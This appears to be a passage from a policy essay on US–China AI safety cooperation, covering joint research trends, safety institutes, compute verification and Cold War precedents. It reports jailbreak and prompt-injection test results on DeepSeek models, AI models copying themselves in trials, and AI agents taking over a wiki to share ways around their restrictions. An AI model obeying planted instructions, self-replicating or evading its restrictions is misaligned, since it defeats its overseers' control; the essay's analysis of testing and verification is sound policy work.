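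Whether joint AI research as a whole is declining depends on the measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Zhang's work puts the peak of US–China partnership in AI in 2019. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* gives the same peak year for technical research more broadly, and adds that the United States is still China's largest partner. But the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown project, found that joint AI papers rose by about 3% from 2020 to 2021. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China research of all kinds fell by 5% in 2021.

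Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of joint papers with their share of China's output. Suppose Chinese researchers wrote 1,000 papers one year, 200 of them with Americans, and 2,000 papers five years later, 250 with Americans. The number of joint papers would have risen by a quarter, while their share of China's output would have fallen from 20% to 12.5%.

Between 2018 and 2022, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell in all 20 fields that *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examined. It fell by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. If American security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The growth of research inside China explains the pattern better.

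Politics may affect collaboration more in machine learning, the field closest to frontier models, than in other areas of AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading AI conferences and finds that the China–US pair accounted for about 12.4% of all international collaboration between 2020 and 2024, more than any other pair. In machine learning the figure was about 8%, and American researchers worked more with British and German colleagues than with Chinese ones. The study suggests that worsening relations explain the lower share, but doesn't test other explanations.

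Many joint papers also depend on individuals with ties to both countries, such as a Chinese student who moves to an American university and keeps writing with a former supervisor. The number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, according to an analysis cited by Scientific American.

In March 2026 the handbook for the NeurIPS conference linked to a broad US government list of sanctioned entities, which seemed to bar Chinese companies such as Huawei and SenseTime from contributing, The Wire China reports. China had just overtaken the United States in the number of papers at the conference. The organisers reversed the rule after four days and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers accepted at the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists,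 and some Chinese researchers decided not to submit.

Mengye Ren of New York University, who handled communications for the 2025 conference, told WIRED that he sees very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. That is an overstatement, given the 141 papers WIRED counted. He also said that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Any effect of that worry on joint research would not show up in a count of papers until years later.

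### The science agreement and the safety institutes

The United States and China signed their first science and technology agreement in 1979, soon after they established diplomatic relations. It let government agencies work together on subjects such as influenza and earthquakes. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December the two governments renewed it for five years. The Biden administration negotiated a narrower scope, which The Strategist describes as part of a trend towards restriction under three American administrations.

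The renewed agreement covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Because the exclusion applies to the whole field, an American agency could hardly use the agreement to test AI models, even for safety purposes. Universities and companies can still work together, since the agreement governs only cooperation between the two governments.

Governments have run joint tests of AI models, but without China. An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as host. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In a trial, several members tested the same model, using software from the British and Singaporean members, to see how well their methods agreed. The American and British institutes also published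 a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model that December.

China had no obvious institute to send at the time. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit. Its founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Lab and a think tank under the industry ministry, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a pivotal step for China but warns that it faces domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension.

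CnAISDA connects existing institutions and is not a single testing laboratory like the British institute. An American official proposing a joint test would probably have to deal with one of its members, which may not be able to speak for the others.

The Trump administration meanwhile dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became CAISI in June 2025, and by December the international network had dropped the word too, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities, and did so again with its British counterpart in 2026, so the article overstates the change there when it describes the renaming as part of a decisive move from governance to deregulation.

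Bessent has come closest to proposing something similar with China. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the two countries would write a protocol on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of AI models (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). The Straits Times reported that by November the emphasis had moved to exchanging methods for testing models. Such an exchange would be dialogue rather than joint research. Neither government has announced that one took place, so it is still a plan and has no grade.

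### Studying the other country's models alone

CAISI has studied Chinese models more thoroughly than any joint project has. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the DeepSeek and Kimi models of 2026.

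These tests need no Chinese permission, because anyone can download the models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so Chinese researchers can more easily study American models with open weights. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University reported that a Meta model had made a working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and an Alibaba model in 90%.

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. It released a second version in July 2026, and its next update reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed an important threshold, according to AI Safety in China.

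A developer can learn from a foreign test without talking to the testers. For example, DeepSeek's engineers could read CAISI's results and strengthen the safeguards that failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours what it calls AI safety in parallel. It argues that the two countries don't need to agree to do the same things for now, because the priority is for both to get better at building AI safely. They could still warn each other about new threats and share ways to detect dangerous abilities.

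But when only one country runs the tests, it can easily use the results as advertising. When CAISI published its DeepSeek findings, Lutnick presented them as evidence that American AI was better and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese developer may reasonably suspect that the testers chose comparisons that favoured American models. That suspicion would be much harder to sustain if a Chinese institute ran the same tests on the same DeepSeek model and got similar results.

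### Consensus documents

Scientists from the two countries have had more success agreeing on what the risks are and what to study. They have contributed to the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and to two larger projects.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries drew up in April 2025. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies some work as being in everyone's interest, and compares it to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share.

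The Singapore Consensus is a text agreed among researchers, who could not commit their employers or governments to anything. It sets out questions but does not answer them, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could both adopt the whole list without sharing any results.

The International AI Safety Report is more substantial, because its writers have to agree on what the evidence shows. Bengio chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version of May 2024. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

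More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated or supported the experts behind the 2026 report, according to China Daily. Bengio told *Time* that the American government had commented on drafts but declined to support the final version. American scientists and companies still contributed.

China's continued support for the *International AI Safety Report* does not commit it to the findings, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. The report has gone through several editions, so it counts as a working mechanism, though an international one that Washington no longer fully supports. It already gives scholars a common reference. Xiao relies on it in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* when she urges the two countries to work on the threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

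### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research the two countries could do together without harming themselves. They consider four risks:

- the work could make the most advanced AI models anywhere more capable;
- it could help a rival catch up or pull ahead;
- it could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weapons or power grids;
- a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

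They apply these to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Measuring the compute a training run used | Secrets about chips and data centres, hidden backdoors | Better suited |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries may promote rules that favour their own companies | Better suited |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Misuse of the computers, tampering | Harder |
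| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Secrets about weapons or networks, techniques that improve a model | Harder |

Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against the two harder areas, and they don't estimate how much good joint work would do in any area. Those benefits matter when choosing a project, because a shared glossary carries almost no risk but does much less good than a reliable way to check a limit on training. All the paper's authors work at Western institutions, so Chinese researchers might rank the risks differently. Chinese researchers have more reason to fear a backdoor in American hardware than an American partner catching up with them.

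**Measuring compute.** If American and Chinese engineers built a network tap that estimates how many operations a group of chips has performed, the project would do little for either country's AI, because nobody learns how to train a better model by counting operations. A test server with eight Nvidia H100 chips would not help much either. In 90 days, it could perform about one eight-hundredth of the operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-4.

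Secrecy is a bigger problem. The engineers may need to know how a chip exchanges data, and an inspector who later installs the device could learn how a data centre is secured. The engineers could reduce this risk by building a device that works without access to the chip's internal design. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, similarly limited aircraft to certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

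Either side could also sabotage the device. An engineer might add a flaw that makes it undercount when traffic follows a pattern known only to his government. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make sabotage riskier, although programmers have sometimes overlooked serious flaws in open-source software for years.

Tests for biological weapons knowledge measure whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. To write good questions, experts have to identify the steps that would stop an amateur, and the answer key explains how to get past them. Sharing the answer key would give a rival, and anyone who stole it from that rival, some of the knowledge the test is meant to protect.

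The testing methods are also sensitive. Testers try to get a model's best performance, since a weak attempt could make it look safer than it is. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a technique that brings out hidden ability in a test can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling a model to think step by step once had this effect. A government that wanted a model to help design weapons could also use its test score to measure progress.

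Yet lists of good subjects for cooperation often include biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings proposal includes them, according to Observatorio Global's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*. The two countries have a strong common interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, but that doesn't make the test safe to share.

The two countries could share a testing procedure and keep their questions secret. For example, CAISI and a Chinese institute could both download the same open-weight model and give it the same 200 harmless questions about university biology. If one institute reported a score of 62% and the other 48%, the difference would come mostly from how they ran the test. They could then find the cause. Perhaps one institute had let the model think for longer. After that, each could use its own secret questions on its own country's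 models, and a statement that a model had scored below some threshold would be more informative to the other side.

This would still require trust, because neither institute could check the other's secret questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of secure testing systems that keep test data private. If these systems could withstand a determined state, an institute could test a rival's model without showing its questions to the developer.

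### The joint nuclear test measurements of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union used joint research to settle a dispute about verification. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate did not ratify it because the two governments could not agree on how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred seismographs, which can work from far away.

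In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. They used both methods at both sites. In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December.

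The scientists measured only the size of the explosion. A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the 1990 rules provided for equipment to block them. A device for measuring compute would need the same kind of filter, so that it could report the number of operations without revealing the model.

Unofficial work had come first here too. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismographs near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Their work showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments there.

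Still, the two countries had signed the treaty 14 years before the experiment, and by 1988 both Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted arms control. The scientists removed a technical obstacle to a deal their leaders already favoured. The US and China have not agreed on a limit on AI to verify, so a successful experiment with chips could not have the same immediate effect. But they could learn from it whether a limit could be verified, which they would want to know before negotiating one.

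### The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

China and the United States have tried something similar themselves. From the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They studied how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard and track nuclear material. In the summer of 1998 they demonstrated a protection system with cameras, sensors and entry controls at a nuclear institute near Beijing.

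The exchanges ended amid an American scandal about Chinese spying. On 25 May 1999, a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. The committee treated contacts between scientists as one way secrets could leak. After that, American laboratories could hardly continue to host Chinese weapons scientists. China also had reason to stop, because American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, and it had suspended arms control talks with the United States.

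It is unclear how much the exchanges contributed to any loss of secrets. American intelligence agencies found in an April 1999 assessment that China had obtained classified weapons information through spying. They also listed contacts with scientists, published material and China's own research as sources of its progress, and said nobody could determine how much each had contributed. Later that year, scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for errors and unsupported conclusions.

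The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with spying for China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

Some of the work later resumed. American and Chinese officials held another demonstration of nuclear security technology in Beijing in 2005 and opened a training centre there in 2016. The focus on locks, sensors and record-keeping helped, because these reveal very little about how a warhead works. The weapons laboratories' direct exchanges on verification do not seem to have recovered in the same way.

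An AI project would be safer from such a scandal if its members knew no secrets. University researchers who study verification on ordinary chips would be better candidates than staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, who know how unreleased models work. But the academics know less about the largest data centres, so company engineers would eventually have to check whether a verification method works there. Separate national teams could each test the shared method on their own equipment.

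### Security objections and replies

Critics of joint research worry that safety methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give better ones, began partly as safety research. In 2022, OpenAI used it on GPT-3 models, and people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Any Chinese partner in that project would have learned a valuable technique.

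OpenAI published the method anyway, so a partnership would have given China a head start of only a few months. The objection is much stronger for work that companies keep secret. A joint project should therefore start from published methods and publish its own results. This would also make the project legally simpler, because American export controls generally do not cover published research.

A related objection is that China would gain more because it is behind. American officials already accuse Chinese developers of distillation, as The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* notes, and closer contact could give those developers more to copy. But Bessent says the American lead makes talks with China possible, Avcioglu reports.

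The United States would also benefit from safer Chinese models. If a Chinese open-weight model helped a terrorist make a weapon, Americans could be among the victims. A safeguard that Chinese developers learned from an American partner would protect both countries, as long as it didn't also make the model more capable.

The espionage objection is harder to answer. The request in Singapore for access to Anthropic's Mythos shows how a safety discussion can turn into an attempt to obtain something else. Screening participants would not solve this, because a researcher who joins in good faith can come under pressure later. Limiting what the project contains is safer.

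Cutting off contact also has drawbacks. American universities recruit fewer strong Chinese students, according to a professor who spoke anonymously to The Wire China, and Western developers have adopted techniques from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But these drawbacks mostly affect AI research in general, so they are a weaker argument for official projects on sensitive subjects such as biological weapons.

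The two countries could also share some safety work without a joint project. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing how the warheads worked. The Americans did not need Soviet secrets in return, because an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered them too. An American laboratory that found a reliable way to stop people from removing an open-weight model's safeguards could likewise publish the method for Chinese developers to use.

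## Does talking lead to restraint?

Most advocates of talks between the United States and China argue that if officials and experts keep meeting, they will eventually reach an agreement that changes what the two countries do. The closest precedent, a 2015 agreement on hacking, gives this argument some support, but the threat of sanctions seems to have done more than the talks.

### The case for talking first

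The argument that talking leads to restraint depends on four claims. Regular talks give both sides shared definitions and people they know. These make a later commitment easier to negotiate and less politically risky. Leaders adopt that commitment when they need something to agree on. What each country gives up to keep the talks going is worth less than the result. If any of these claims is false, the talks may still be useful, but they won't produce restraint.

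Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, gives a good example of the middle links. China had cut off talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Beran says that her colleagues used unofficial talks to float ideas about who should meet and what they should discuss. They then took the ideas into official negotiations, and Biden and Xi restored the military talks at Woodside. This is better evidence than most participants offer, because Beran describes how the ideas reached the negotiators. But the result was more talks, so it is little evidence about restraint.

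The United States and China may not need official talks to arrive at shared definitions of AI risk. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee released a safety framework whose listed risks include models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from test environments. American developers worry about the same things, though the two governments had barely discussed AI by then. The countries still differ on who may inspect a model and when. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but that the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to follow a model's training. Officials could make more progress by discussing that difference than by comparing definitions.

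The talks also have to last long enough to matter, and China has often broken them off in protest. It suspended a working group on hacking in 2014, military talks in 2022 and talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024.

Advocates say that talking has little downside. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Imran Khalid calls cooperation the cheaper and safer course in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026). He points out that China had no part in an incident in spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and posted there about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. A lead over China does not protect Americans from their own companies' accidents, but talks with China would not have stopped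 those agents either. Closer monitoring by OpenAI might have stopped them.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. As with many proposed AI commitments, each country could gain by cheating in secret. But private security companies were already tracking the hackers, so outsiders could partly check whether the hacking continued.

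The promise still allowed both countries to spy for national security. Segal and Laskai point out in *A New Old Threat* that this might permit attacks on defence contractors, or on companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses.

The agreement followed two and a half years of growing American pressure. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant reported that a group linked to the Chinese army had hacked 141 companies. The two governments opened a working group on hacking that year, but China suspended it in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. Press reports suggested he might impose them just before Xi's state visit that September, which could have led Xi to cancel (Morrison, 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). Beijing sent a high-level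 delegation to Washington, and the two sides reached a deal after four days of talks.

Nine months later, FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, studied the effects in *Redline Drawn* (2016). The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It identified 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States, and counted how many were active each month. The figures below come from China Digital Times' *Chinese hacking activity despite continued threats* (2016), FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

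| Month | Active break-ins | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | Mandiant publishes its report |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the charges |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than five | Eight months after the agreement |

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The working group was no longer meeting by then, so regular dialogue can't explain why it began. FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several influences, along with Xi's reorganisation of the army, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure.

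Still, the decline sped up around the time of the agreement. The number of active break-ins fell by about two a month between April 2014 and July 2015. At that pace, about 20 would still have been active in May 2016, but FireEye found fewer than five. Some of the extra decline came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

The last figure is probably too low. Hackers often go unnoticed for months, so in June 2016 FireEye could not yet have known about every break-in active in May. Segal and Laskai add that the hackers may have become harder to trace. Some also moved to other targets. Reuters' *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US* (2016) reports that a researcher at the security company Kaspersky saw a flurry of new attacks on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies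 in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*. The US Trade Representative (USTR) found that commercial hacking had become more frequent and sophisticated. USTR's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions as saying the commitment "has not been kept".

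USTR was building the case for tariffs, and not all its evidence shows a violation. One of its main examples is an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers for stealing jet engine secrets, but the hacking in that case ended in May 2015, before the agreement. Private security companies offer stronger evidence, because several reported new attacks on American companies.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return of hacking. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected army units to more skilled spies. Or it may have stopped because relations were good, and resumed when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The timing slightly favours the first explanation. An executive at the security company CrowdStrike said in September 2018 that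 activity had been picking up for a year and a half, or since about March 2017, and the United States did not open its trade investigation until August 2017.

On either explanation, China's conduct changed for at least a year, and the threat of sanctions was probably the main reason it agreed to the deal. But talks also played a role, because negotiators had to specify which hacking would stop. China later accepted the same distinction between commercial and security spying in agreements with Australia, Canada and Britain.

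Promises made in regular meetings, without a similar threat, had less effect. Morrison reports that USTR counts at least eight occasions between 2010 and 2016, most of them in annual economic dialogues, when China promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. USTR still had the same complaint in 2018, so the dialogues apparently did not make the promise harder to break. China denied the practice, and foreign companies were reluctant to speak publicly because they feared retaliation, so there was no equivalent of FireEye's count.

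### The road to the 1963 test ban

The first formal talks on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, after a summer in which experts from East and West had studied how to detect explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed, and within about two months it carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared many of these tests during the negotiations.

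The negotiators in Geneva met more than 300 times without agreeing on inspections. The public was already alarmed about radioactive fallout when the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders. Khrushchev's growing split with China also gave him a reason to seek better relations with Washington. In July 1963 the three governments gave up on banning underground tests because they could not agree how to verify such a ban. They settled the rest in about ten days and signed the treaty on 5 August.

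The Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed four years and nine months after the first negotiating session. At that pace, the AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 would produce a treaty in early 2029, but officials have met for them only twice on record. Once the leaders wanted a test ban, diplomats could finish the treaty within weeks because the long negotiations had already taught them which tests each country could detect from outside and left them a 1962 draft to work from. The negotiations didn't persuade the leaders to sign.

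China rejected the treaty, calling it a fraud by countries that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb in the open air in October 1964. This fits McGuire's doubt that a country will accept a limit while it is behind.

### Relying on the American lead

Seth Center, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva in 2024, says the Americans took the talks seriously while the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". In WBOI's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he warns that Beijing may see the American debate about slowing down as an opportunity for Chinese companies to sell their models around the world while the Americans worry about safety.

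The case against talks is strongest when it includes what the United States loses by waiting. If Washington delays a chip rule to protect a meeting, Chinese companies gain computing power every month and the meeting is all the United States gets in return. A lead does not depend on China's consent, and American companies could use it to slow down and make their models safer. Beijing's behaviour in 2015 also suggests that it responds more to pressure than to patient discussion.

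One reply is that the AI talks probably did not cause the long pause in new chip restrictions before November 2026. Critical minerals and Huang's lobbying explain the pause better, and the current dialogue did not exist for much of that time. Another reply is that a lead in AI doesn't help when the danger is a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese government network, having the better model would not convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident.

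Center doesn't want to end the talks. He favours cooperation on a few narrow security risks, with a way to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to. He also thinks more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously than in 2024, and that China's leaders speak about them more openly. He differs from the advocates mainly in that he expects less from talks and is willing to give up less for them.

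### The Chinese complaint and the November chip rule

Beijing makes the opposite complaint, that Washington talks while it tightens its controls. The rule against renting advanced chips abroad came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, had pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The timing and Bessent's role would help a Chinese official argue that the dialogue is a distraction. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

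Americans can reply that they promised nothing about chips in the AI dialogue. Before Shenzhen, Bessent spoke openly of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reports. The rule may not have been part of a plan to deceive Beijing either. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that it was made hastily because of domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. But a domestic motive does not reduce the harm to a Chinese company that loses its computing power.

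Xi raised AI safety in Shenzhen, and the Chinese readout did not mention chips. This response is evidence against the strong versions of both complaints. If Beijing wanted talks only to win relief from the controls, it would likely have refused to discuss AI safety until Washington withdrew the rule, and if it thought the controls made talks worthless, it would likely have lost interest.

But Xi also had other reasons to hold the meeting, since he was hosting a regional summit and the tariff truce was about to expire. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the silence on chips was unsurprising because Beijing was focused on the broader direction of relations. The officials' exchange on AI due that month would be a better test, since less was at stake. If China let it lapse because of the rule, that would show the controls had harmed the dialogue.

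### Trading chip controls for cooperation

China probably wants some relief from the controls more than anything else from the United States on AI. Supporters of a trade can argue that Washington has little else to offer and already treats the controls as negotiable. It seems to have held back new restrictions in return for critical minerals, so it could do the same for a safety agreement that might prevent a disaster.

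The main objection to trading chips for cooperation is that China could stop cooperating the day after the chips arrive and still keep them. More chips in China would also shrink the American lead and make a later limit on computing harder to verify. And if Washington rewards China for addressing dangers that threaten China too, Beijing has a reason to withhold cooperation again.

Offering to rent chips to China would be safer than offering to sell them. Suppose the United States licensed a data centre in Malaysia to serve a Chinese company for six months at a time, and renewed the licence only if Beijing had answered warnings about AI incidents. If China stopped answering, Washington could let the licence lapse. The Chinese company would keep whatever it had trained in those months, but the chips would stay in Malaysia. American officials would still have to judge whether China's answers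 were honest.

Even this looks politically unlikely. The House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access in January 2026, VOA reports, and the Republican chairman of its China committee, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accuses the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep chips from China. After Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the proper chip restrictions to be in place, according to Mint.

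### Talks as cover for a race

People who want AI development to slow down have a different reason to distrust the talks. A government under pressure to act can point to a dialogue, a planned hotline and the next summit, none of which requires a company to do anything. Each meeting makes the government look responsible and reduces the pressure for real limits. Trump, for example, ruled out "brakes" the day after Xi's September visit ended.

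The test ban offers some support for this view. Once testing moved underground, there was less fallout and people worried less, but the arms race continued. The United States carried out roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing the treaty.

But talks do this kind of harm only if they replace something better. There is no sign that either government would have accepted a limit on AI without the dialogue. The 1963 treaty also ended American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which was worthwhile even though the arms race continued. Published promises can also add to the pressure. Outsiders can ask what happened to the November exchange on AI because both governments gave a deadline for it.

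### What evidence would settle the dispute

These disagreements come down to a few questions about how the two governments behave, and future events could help to answer them.

| Question | Evidence in favour of talks | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Can talks change conduct without a threat? | A government restrains a company after a warning from the other, with no sanctions pending | Conduct changes only when penalties are close |
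| Does Beijing want safety or relief? | China accepts a small step, such as a standard form for alerts, while the controls stay | China makes each step depend on chips |
| Do talks weaken the controls? | Washington enforces the chip rule while talks continue | Washington delays enforcement to protect a meeting |
| Do talks replace rules at home? | New duties for companies follow from the talks | Officials cite the talks as a reason to reject such duties |

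The question about the controls may be answered first, when the chip rule's deadline for foreign data centres arrives in February 2027. If the Commerce Department grants many licences while the two governments are negotiating, critics will have grounds to argue that the talks are reducing the United States' lead. The timing alone would not prove this, because the department could also have commercial reasons for granting them.

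It will be harder to find out whether talks change conduct. FireEye could test the hacking agreement because its records went back more than two years before Obama and Xi made their promise. Nobody seems to keep a comparable record of how often American and Chinese AI agents break into the other country's systems. If the two governments promised to prevent such break-ins, researchers would need a record from before the promise to tell whether it made any difference.
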